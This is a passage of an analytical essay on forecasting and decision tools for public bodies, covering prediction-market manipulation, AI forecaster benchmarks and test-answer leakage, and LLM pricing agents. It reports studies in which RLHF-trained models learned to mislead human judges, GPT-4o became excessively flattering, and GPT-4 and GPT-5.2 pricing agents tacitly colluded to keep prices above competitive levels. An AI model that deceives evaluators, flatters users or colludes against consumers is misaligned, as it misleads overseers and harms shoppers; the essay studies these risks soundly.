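The fear could also have helped cause a war. In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert. If NATO had then raised its own readiness, Soviet observers would have seen the signs they were looking for. The American officers in charge did nothing. The Advisory Board thought this was the right decision, though the officers had made it on instinct and without guidance.

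Historians disagree about how close war came. The Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive, a research group that fought for 12 years to have the board's review released, calls the review the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that RYAN was still little more than a research project in 1983 and that Soviet leaders never considered striking first. In July 1981 the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, told his East German counterpart that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

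The Advisory Board wrote before historians could use those archives, and it relied partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer from the London office who had defected. RYAN is therefore weak evidence that a forecasting programme nearly started a nuclear war. It is better evidence that asking for alarming signs produces reports of them, though the account of what happened in London probably also relies heavily on Gordievsky.

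Language models make this mistake easy to repeat. If officers ask a model to search thousands of documents for signs that the barrier's contractor will go bankrupt, it will almost certainly find some. The officers also need to know how often the same signs appear in documents about contractors that stayed in business.

American analysts made the opposite mistake. In 1984 they confidently declared that the Soviet fear was propaganda, and explained away facts that didn't fit. The Advisory Board recommended that in such cases analysts set out a few possible explanations, each with a rough probability and the harm that wrongly rejecting it would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the fear is real, in which case ignoring it would do 100 units of harm, and a 90% chance that it is propaganda, in which case taking it seriously would do 5. The expected harm from ignoring it is 10, against 4.5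 from taking it seriously, even though propaganda is much more likely.

### When the better policy has the worse forecast

A council usually wants to know what would happen under each of its options. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that the council makes a certain choice. That probability can differ from the effect of the choice, because the choice may also be evidence about the circumstances in which the council made it.

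Suppose the river city repairs its old wall every year and can hire either a national contractor (policy X) or a local one (policy Y). The policy succeeds if the work finishes before winter. In half of all years there is a crisis, and central government sends money and engineers, so the work usually finishes on time whichever contractor does it. In the other half, which are calm, the city gets no help.

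| | Success in a crisis | Success in a calm year | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |
| Policy Y | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |

Policy Y is better by five percentage points in either kind of year. But the council tends to call in the national contractor when it is worried, so it chooses X in 90% of crises and only 10% of calm years. As a result, 90% of the years with policy X are crises, compared with 10% of the years with policy Y. A forecaster who knows all this but not what kind of year is coming will correctly give these conditional forecasts:

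success if the council chooses X = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5%

success if the council chooses Y = 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.5%

The worse policy leads by 31 points because it gets the credit for the government's help. If the council trusts these forecasts and chooses X every year, X's success rate will fall to 67.5%. The officers may wonder why, but they won't discover that the forecast for Y was misleading, because they never try Y.

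Betting doesn't solve the problem. In a decision market, people trade on how each option would turn out, and the organisers cancel all trades on the options the council rejects. A trader can sensibly pay up to 85.5p for a £1 contract on policy X, because the trade will stand only if the council chooses X, which it mostly does in crises.

The misleading gap disappears if the forecasters know what kind of year it is. The council should therefore publish what it knows before it asks for forecasts, and ask for separate forecasts for crisis years and calm years. This won't work if councillors act on information they can't disclose, such as a private warning from a minister, or if they don't realise what is influencing them.

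Another remedy is to make some choices at random. The council could draw lots between X and Y in one year out of 20 and ask forecasters only about those years. Crises would then be equally common under both policies, and accurate forecasts would be 67.5% for X and 72.5% for Y. If the council chooses Y in all other years, it ends up with X, the worse policy, in one year out of 40, which lowers its average success rate by only about an eighth of a percentage point.

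Lotteries suit small, repeated decisions, such as which streets get flood doors first, but they are a poor way to decide on a barrier that the city will build only once. Councillors could hardly defend spending most of the capital budget on the result of a draw. If forecasters expect them to ignore a result they dislike, the forecasts will be misleading again. In a decision market, the organisers would also cancel at least 19 trades out of 20, which leaves traders little reason to do careful research.

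For a single large decision, officers can ask an explicitly causal question: how likely would the work be to finish on time if the council had to choose Y, whatever kind of year it turned out to be? This costs nothing, but nobody can fully score the answers, because the council never sees what the rejected option would have achieved. An AI forecasting system trained on past records may also just repeat the 85.5%. Officers can check for this by testing it on similar invented cases where they know the right answer. They can also ask what else usually differs when councils choose X. If another city has compared the two policies in a randomised trial, its results deserve more weight than either answer.

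### Pushing a market price

Anyone with money can change a prediction market's price, at least until other traders change it back. A boatyard owner who would lose millions if the barrier went ahead could bet heavily against a flood to make the barrier look unnecessary, and treat any losses as the cost of lobbying. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) note in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that politicians have often bet on themselves to make their chances look better. Critics also warned of manipulation before the Policy Analysis Market, a planned American market on geopolitical events, was cancelled in 2003.

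The usual reply is that other traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price. If a contract is worth 20p and someone pushes its price down to 15p, others can buy it for 5p less than it is worth, and their buying pushes the price back up. A laboratory experiment published in 2006 by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter supported this view. Some traders had an extra incentive to raise the price and tried to do so, but the others adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and the market was no less accurate. Hanson and Oprea later argued that a manipulator can even improve accuracy. Colin Camerer placed large bets on particular horses at a racetrack and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

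Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment on 817 real markets on the site Manifold, where traders used a currency they could turn into charitable donations. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone. The two manipulated groups therefore started about ten points apart. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

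Pushing these prices was very cheap. Manifold's traders deal with a program that holds a stock of "yes" shares and a stock of "no" shares, and the price of "yes" is the "no" stock's share of the total. In a typical new market, the program adds a buyer's money to both stocks, then hands over "yes" shares until the two stocks multiplied together give the same number as before. With 1,000 shares in each stock, the price is 50%. A buyer who spends x units raises it to

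price = (1,000 + x)² / [(1,000 + x)² + 1,000²]

Raising the price to 55% takes about 106 units, then worth roughly $1.06. With stocks 100 times as large, the same increase would cost 100 times as much. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points, and the average market in their study had only 27 traders.

Their results may therefore be a poor guide to a busy market on a presidential election. They repeated the experiment on 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, with pushes of four points that cost about $16 on average. The effect was still there after six days, though it seemed to fade faster than in the main experiment. In that experiment, markets with more traders than the median reversed 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets on questions that Metaculus also covered reversed 47%,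 compared with 23% for the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

The pushes lasted partly because traders have limited money and dislike risk, so each corrects only part of a price that looks wrong. In a simulation with 11 traders who held different beliefs, a push of five points reversed by only about 40%. Traders may also take the new price as a sign that someone knows something they don't. In the laboratory and at the racetrack, traders probably had a clearer idea of the right price, so they could more easily recognise a wrong one.

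A market on one city's river would probably be small, so it would resemble Rasooly and Rozzi's markets more than a national election market. If the council had agreed to build the barrier when the price passed 30%, an opponent might be able to hold it at 27% for a few pounds. Averaging the price over a month wouldn't help much, since more than two-thirds of the push in their study remained after 30 days. Officers should find out how much money it would take to move the price by five points, give the price little weight if the amount is small, and avoid tying the decision to a fixed price. Rasooly and Rozzi measured only prices, so their study doesn't show that anyone has changed a policy this way.

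### Pressure on the people who settle bets

A trader can also make money by changing the recorded outcome. Suppose a market pays out if a river reaches five metres, and on the last day it is at 4.99 metres. Someone with 50,000 contracts will gain £50,000 if the duty officer writes down 5.00, and may try to bribe or threaten the officer. A local reporter whose article settles the question could face the same pressure without having agreed to referee the market. On Manifold, users create most of the questions and also decide how they turned out.

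Larger markets may not solve the problem of manipulation. They are harder to move by trading, but with more money at stake, people have more reason to influence the person who settles the bet. A false entry in the river records would also do lasting damage, because the council may use the same records to plan its next wall.

Traders can also change some outcomes. A contractor who has bet that the barrier will finish late can work slowly, and a councillor who has bet that the council will approve it can vote for it. Organisers can reduce these risks by barring such people from trading, limiting the size of bets, and settling questions with automatic readings from two gauges named in advance.

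### AI traders

AI traders might make small markets harder to manipulate, because they can watch thousands of questions that no person would bother with. Some AI systems are clearly skilled. In a recent Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, a system from the company Preseen came third, behind two people. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports this result and rates the best people and the best AI systems about equal. It also mentions a founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, replies that the excitement goes beyond what anyone has measured. Hatch's firm, Good Judgment, works with human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but Hatch fairly points out that the superforecasters' predictions on ForecastBench are two years old and that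 AI systems are now answering different questions.

Even a very accurate trader may not undo a manipulation. Automated programs did a large share of the trading on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment, which began in December 2023, and the manipulations still had lasting effects on prices. Today's AI agents are probably much better at judging what a contract is worth, but if many of them run on similar models, they may agree on a wrong price and trade against anyone who tries to correct it.

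Traders may also treat the price itself as evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, some traders averaged their own estimate with the market price. The more weight they gave the price, the less it moved back after someone pushed it, and when they relied on the price alone, it did not move back at all. An AI forecasting system that finds market prices in its search results could do the same. If its own estimate of the flood risk is 20%, someone has pushed the market from 20% to 30%, and the system weights the two equally, it will report 25%. Officers who consult both will see 30% and 25% and may take the second figure as support for the first, although a single bet raised both. Officers can avoid this by blocking prediction markets from the system's search and comparing its forecast with the market price afterwards.

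## Good test scores and misplaced trust

Officers in the river city who have kept market prices out of their forecasting system must still decide how far to trust its 20% flood estimate. They will probably start with the system's scores on public tests, where the best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best people. But a high score can mislead a council if the system had help on the tests that the council can't give it, or if the test questions differed from the council's own.

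### How accurate AI forecasters are now

The newest results come from Metaculus, which asked AI systems and ten of its top human forecasters the same questions in summer 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the human team beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where 0 is a tie. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large more than 90% of the time, so the result was effectively a draw. In the second quarter of 2025, the human team had won by 20 points.

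Only the best systems achieved that draw. A team of all 274 AI entrants did 12 points worse than the human team, and people took the top four places on the individual leaderboard. A product advertised as an AI forecaster could therefore be much worse at forecasting than a skilled person.

In 2026, an AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). That August, de Neufville withdrew an earlier judgment that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the companies in these contests, but still calls the Cup results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Luck matters a lot in such a short contest. Preseen's system came third in spring but was down to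 40th partway through the summer, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### ForecastBench and its critics

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgment in some ways, because AI systems have an obvious advantage on dataset questions, where they can look up data and work out how often something has happened before.

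ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which turns the Brier score into a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a score of 50, and one with perfect foresight gets 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives recent scores of 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for an ordinary person. A forecaster could also get 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. Harford argues that even the best forecasters, though much better than guesswork, are far from knowing the future.

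In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that parity would arrive in November 2026.

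A test with too few questions can miss a real difference in skill between two forecasters, so a finding of no significant difference doesn't prove they are equally good. The Institute acknowledges that the margins of error are large, and says the results fit equal skill better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects mainly to the human baseline. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating, so the Institute has to estimate how hard those questions were compared with today's. Good Judgment's own teams discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and the firm cites trial evidence that teams beat individuals. It says AI hasn't matched those teams in its client work, but admits the sample is small. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench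 Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April, adds that AI developers now know exactly where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them.

The firm is right about the old human baseline, and the Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence of parity because the people and the AI systems forecast the same new questions.

### Forecasters who see the market price

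ForecastBench also gives its entrants a large hint. Each market question comes with the market's own price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can score well by repeating it. The answers of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post from August, worked out what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged:

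| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The models that ForecastBench runs as a baseline did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't shown the market price. When they were shown the price, they would have done even better by copying it.

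Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, two did significantly better, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, but luck could explain both. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that they might have had no real advantage or disadvantage, and a test that wrongly picks out 2.5% of such entries as better than the market would pick out about two.

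Those two may still be better than the market. Other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests, so their results are less likely to be lucky ones picked from hundreds of entries, and each passes when tested alone. But the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 settled questions. The analysis also gives little reason to prefer people to AI, since the superforecasters failed the corrected test too. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known research group, does favour people. It found that general-purpose models added almost nothing beyond the price while superforecasters added far more, but it had only one round of human forecasts.

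In a separate Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. The firm says its superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but the Brier penalty for a 92% forecast was only 0.0064, so this one win is weak evidence of superior judgment.

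For the council, the fall from 68.1 to 51.5 matters more than the order of the leaderboard. There will be no busy market on whether the river will overtop the wall, so a system whose score depends on market prices could be nearly useless on that question. Specialised systems do far more research than ForecastBench's baseline models, so they may lose much less without prices, but Dominus had no matching comparison for them. Officers should ask the supplier for one.

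They should also compare only scores from the same date. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed. ForecastBench adjusts everyone's score for the difficulty of its whole pool of market questions, which had become harder.

### When the model has read the answers

Developers can test a forecasting model quickly by asking about past events, but its training text may include the outcomes. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) measured how much this leakage can inflate a model's score. Douven gave 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold to 15 models without web search. Ten were large commercial models, and five were small enough to run on a user's own computer.

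On the first 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the large models' average. On 94 questions that settled after every model's training had ended, their score was only 8.9% worse.

| Brier score of the average forecast | First 208 questions | 94 questions settled after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten large models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |

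The gap shrank because the large models did worse, as they would if they had been remembering some of the earlier answers. GPT-5.2 was right on 78% of the questions that settled before its training ended and 51% of those that settled afterwards. The rankings changed too. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while a small Llama model rose from 14th to sixth, so a council that bought the second-place model based on the old questions might have got worse forecasts than it expected on new ones.

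A different mix of questions could have caused some of this. Douven checked by looking only at the 48 of the original 208 questions that settled after training, and the gap there was 13.4%, still far below 35.8%. The large models had also generally trained on more recent news, which would legitimately help them predict events soon after their training ended, so memory may not explain all of the advantage they lost. On the later questions, both groups scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. These figures are therefore a poor guide to today's forecasting systems, which search for current evidence.

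ForecastBench's leaderboard and the Metaculus contests prevent this kind of leakage by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. *AIA Forecaster* reported parity with superforecasters in November 2025, but on questions whose answers were already known. Search can also leak answers, because a web page with an old date may contain newer text. If a supplier tells the river city that its system "would have predicted" a past flood, officers should ask whether the model's training data, or anything the system retrieved, mentioned that flood.

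### Questions that tests leave out

A system can earn its score fairly without being tested on the questions an institution cares about most. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament scored 297 questions about events that settled between January and May. ForecastBench asks some questions that run for up to ten years, but Good Judgment points out that those settled so far are mostly short-term, and all of them are yes-or-no. The council wants forecasts for the next ten years, including numerical estimates of how deep the water might be and what the barrier would cost.

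Waiting to see whether the wall is overtopped will hardly help officers check the forecast. Suppose the true chance of overtopping within the decade is 10%, half the 20% the system forecast. The wall would then have a 90% chance of staying dry, compared with 80% if the forecast was right, so a dry decade would be only weak evidence that the forecast was too high. Pooling results from other towns is faster but still slow. A 20% risk over ten years is about 2.2% a year, so among 200 similar towns officers would expect four or five floods a year if the forecasts were right, and about two if the real risk was half as large. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, especially as one storm can flood several towns.

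Unusual political questions raise the same difficulty. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's own movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He set the forecasts aside because the question seemed unlike those the systems had forecast well, but he admitted that this was "a bad look".

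That reasoning is defensible but too convenient, since anyone can call the subject of an unwelcome forecast unusual. A council can protect itself by deciding, before it sees any answers, which kinds of question it will trust the system on. Even an accurate 1% forecast would not make campaigning for the treaty pointless, because the value of campaigning depends on how much it raises the treaty's chances, which is a causal question.

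The best evidence that skilled forecasters can go wrong on novel questions comes from forecasts of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

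AI forecasters made the same mistake as people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem during 2026. These problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and in September OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them. Todd lists this solution among the advances that almost nobody predicted.

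One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Todd's list is more worrying because most of the errors are in the same direction, although they are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue. It did, and that one surprise would have made forecasts of revenue, test scores and mathematics all too low.

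The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions from a 2022 contest about long-term risks, so superforecasters' poor record on AI isn't a reason to prefer experts on every topic. The danger is greatest where the past is a bad guide, which could be true of the flood estimate if it relies on rainfall records from a cooler climate.

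Institutions also need conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if something else happens. About a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts. A precise forecast may also be of little use if the question is badly chosen, and Good Judgment reports that in its trials AI struggled to write clear questions and sometimes assumed that data existed when it didn't.

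De Neufville sees an opportunity here for AI. Decision-makers want to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances, and a panel of human forecasters is often too slow and expensive to explore every alternative. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. Harford worries that people lose something by skipping that work. A planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, and research by Tetlock and colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. The council could get some of the benefits of both AI research and group planning by writing its own list of scenarios first and then having the system research each one.

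### Pleasing answers and self-perpetuating trust

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay about AI tools that help people find out what is true, identifies two main risks as these tools improve. The first is that when nobody can check a tool's answers, developers may train it on what users find helpful, which may make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. Forethought considers forecasting safer, except for very long-run forecasts, because events eventually settle most questions. Summaries and policy arguments are harder to score than forecasts of either kind.

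Experiments with language models support this worry. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. The models got no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on a reading task and 18% on a programming task. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed.

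Neither case involved forecasts, but forecasting systems also write explanations. Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly. Officers who can't wait ten years for the outcome may judge the flood estimate by how convincing its explanation is. If a supplier trained its system on those judgments, it would be rewarding the system for writing convincing explanations.

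Forethought also worries that early trust can perpetuate itself. People adopt a tool they trust, its wide use makes it seem more trustworthy, and it may then recommend itself over its rivals. A mediocre tool that arrived first could stay in wide use after better ones appeared, even if nobody intended to mislead anyone.

The evidence for this is much thinner. Forethought offers an argument but no data. The closest precedent in finance is the Gaussian copula. Banks kept using it partly because auditors and rivals did, although many of their own specialists distrusted it. Astral Codex Ten suggests that people may accept a probability of 11% from a machine but find it absurdly precise from a person, and that a well-known AI brand is easier to trust than a panel of unfamiliar forecasters. These are guesses about psychology, and some evidence is in tension with them. Berger and colleagues found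 that people usually kept their own answer when an AI correctly disagreed with them, and Alexander refused to accept the treaty forecasts.

Misplaced trust in short-run forecasting systems is less likely to last, because public contests let anyone see when a leading system drops in the rankings. AI mediators and consultation summarisers have no comparable public rankings. If a ministry adopted a mediocre summariser and trained thousands of officials to use it, the makers of a better one might struggle to show that it was better. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can inspect, and suggests that public-interest groups that can't afford to build their own could evaluate those built by others.

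### New York's fire stations

A model can also give accurate answers about a quantity that only partly reflects what the public needs. From 1969 the New York City-RAND Institute, a joint venture between the city and the research organisation RAND, built mathematical models to help the fire department decide where to station its companies, the crews that operate a fire engine or ladder truck. The analysts could not reliably calculate how many lives or buildings one more company would save. They could estimate how far and how long companies would travel, so they used travel distance and response time as their main measures.

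Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances*, showed that the average distance to the nearest available company roughly follows a simple rule:

average distance = k × √(area / companies available)

The constant k depends on the street layout, and companies already at a fire don't count as available. For example, two districts might each cover four square miles, with k = 0.6. The crowded district has ten companies, two of which are usually busy, and the quiet district has three, all usually free.

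Closing one company in the crowded district raises the average distance from 0.42 to 0.45 miles. Closing one in the quiet district raises it from 0.69 to 0.85 miles. Under the rule, planners who want to keep average distances short everywhere would cut in the crowded district, where the increase is less than a fifth as large.

But if the crowded district has ten times as many fires, the closure there adds more travel in total. On a night when six of its companies are busy, the closure adds about 0.09 miles to the average distance, three times as much as usual. The calculation also leaves out how tired the crews are, how fast fire spreads through old tenements and how soon a second company can arrive. The analysts knew that distance was not the same as safety and had other models for workload, but distance was easier to measure and explain.

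In 1972 the city made a net cut of six fire companies. According to Joe Flood's *The Fires* (2010), a critical history, the institute had recommended closing 13, including some of the busiest in the South Bronx, and opening seven elsewhere. Flood argues that the travel data were poor, that the models gave too little weight to traffic, and that officials protected stations in politically influential neighbourhoods. Seven census tracts in the Bronx lost more than 97% of their buildings to fire and abandonment between 1970 and 1980. In *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), Deborah and Rodrick Wallace argue that the cuts helped fires destroy whole neighbourhoods, which drove residents out and spread disease.

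The models' defenders also have a serious case. Fires had been increasing for years before 1972, landlords were abandoning buildings, and some people were burning them deliberately. The city nearly went bankrupt in 1975 and would have made deep cuts with or without a model. In *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (2004), Linda Green and Peter Kolesar, who was one of the original modellers, count the work as a success and note that many other cities adopted its methods.

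How much of the destruction the closures caused remains uncertain, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. The models probably made the cuts easier to defend, since a small rise in average distance sounds harmless. The fairest criticism is that the city should have tracked deaths and burnt buildings in each affected neighbourhood after every closure, and reopened stations where losses rose. Without a model, officials might have chosen which stations to close purely by political influence, which could have been worse for the South Bronx.

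### The school strike in Minab

People still dispute what part an AI system played in a far deadlier decision during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, because software can work as designed on an old record that nobody checks. The pace of the strikes, about one target every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself prove that the checks were hasty, because many people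 can review targets at once. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and outsiders can't yet tell how much the officers relied on Maven or what they verified themselves.

### Checks before and after adoption

The council's best protection is a record of how well the system answers the council's own questions. Every month, officers can ask it about river levels, the cost of smaller building projects and the completion dates of repairs, and store the answers before the outcomes are known. They should then compare its accuracy with that of simple alternatives, such as the historical frequency or an experienced engineer's estimate. If the system is given the engineer's estimate first, it adds something only if it beats that estimate, just as ForecastBench's entrants have to beat the market price.

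This takes more questions than most councils would expect. Suppose the system's Brier score is truly better than the engineer's by 0.02 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. After 50 questions, the margin of error is about twice the size of the improvement. It shrinks to the size of the improvement after a little over 200 questions. Several councils with similar rivers could pool their questions and reach that number in a year or two.

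Suppliers should state the limits of their evidence next to each forecast. For the flood estimate, they might tell councillors that the system has a good record on yes-or-no questions that settle within six months, but no record on ten-year risks. Councillors could then treat the 20% as one informed opinion and put more weight on the hydrologists' model and the gauge readings. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would be much less useful, because it applies equally to the system's strongest and weakest answers.

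An audit should come from someone who gains nothing if the council keeps the system. The auditor can check which model version produced each forecast, whether the model had access to a market price or a leaked answer, and whether the officers' log includes the failures. The auditor should also look at what happened to the people affected. For the barrier, that means recording flood damage street by street and what happened to the boatyard's tenants, because a good average could hide a disaster for one street or for the tenants. Because suppliers often replace their models, the council's approval should expire after a year, or whenever the model changes, unless the system passes another audit.

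## Stronger tools for people with harmful aims

An accurate flood forecast can help the council's majority send the water into the poorer district downstream. The general argument that good decision tools can harm society in this way has three premises:

- Better forecasts and better coordination help a group reach its aims.
- Some groups' aims harm other people.
- Some groups have better tools than others.

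If these are true, a group can decide better by its own standards and leave society worse off.

Better tools usually help the people who use them, but two companies that both get a skilled AI negotiator may sign the same deal they would have signed without one. Bad forecasts can also mislead people with harmful aims, as alarming reports may have misled Soviet leaders in the early 1980s.

Harmful aims are common if they include the ordinary wish to gain at someone else's expense. For example, a shop that wants higher prices would gain at its customers' expense, even though it isn't malicious.

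Access to the tools is unequal, and not always because of price. Scott Alexander tried AI forecasters in 2026 and reported on Astral Codex Ten that FutureSearch's system took five minutes to answer a question and cost $8. Preseen's had a waiting list, and ordinary chatbots were about 9 to 12 months behind such specialised systems. The boatyard's tenants could afford FutureSearch's system, but they couldn't buy access to Preseen's. Forethought expects AI companies and governments to have a big advantage when far more powerful AI arrives, because they will have the newest models.

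Equal access to the tools would not remove the problem. Even if everyone downstream had the council's flood forecast, the majority could still outvote them. However, the argument shows only that some improvements in decision quality harm society, and the benefits elsewhere could be larger.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level. Human cartels usually have to talk, and their conversations give prosecutors evidence. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI agents could collude without talking.

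In the main experiment, two simulated firms sold competing products for 300 rounds, and a separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave itself notes for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, retaliation, or the fact that the rival was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

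High prices are hard to sustain in this market, because each firm can gain by undercutting the other. Each unit costs 1 to make. The table uses the experiment's demand formula to show what each firm earns per round:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
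| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

A firm that undercuts a rival at the monopoly price gains 7.2 in that round. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the firm earns 11.5 less in every later round than if it had kept its price high, so a patient firm does better not to undercut. Shoppers pay about 31% more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price and buy about 22% less.

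The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. Agents told that undercutting a rival usually increases sales charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. Agents that were instead reminded that profit came first charged substantially more, and sometimes more than a monopolist would.

The agents' notes may explain why, since 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reset the runs to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. On average, sentences about avoiding price wars raised the agent's next price by 0.039, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

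These effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. Retaliation was also mild, since an agent with the profit-first instructions typically charged only about 0.01 less in the round after a rival cut its price by 0.10. The evidence that the agents charge high prices is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why they do.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-first version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, still 22% above the competitive level. A shopkeeper who wants to obey the law may get no warning of this. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

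AI bidders in simulated auctions also colluded under some instructions. They made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6% when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often. Contractors who used such agents in the council's tender for the flood barrier might similarly all quote high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to produce avoided competing by dividing the markets between them.

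Real competitors differ more than the agents in most of these experiments. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents to see which differences restored competition, using the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
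| One with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

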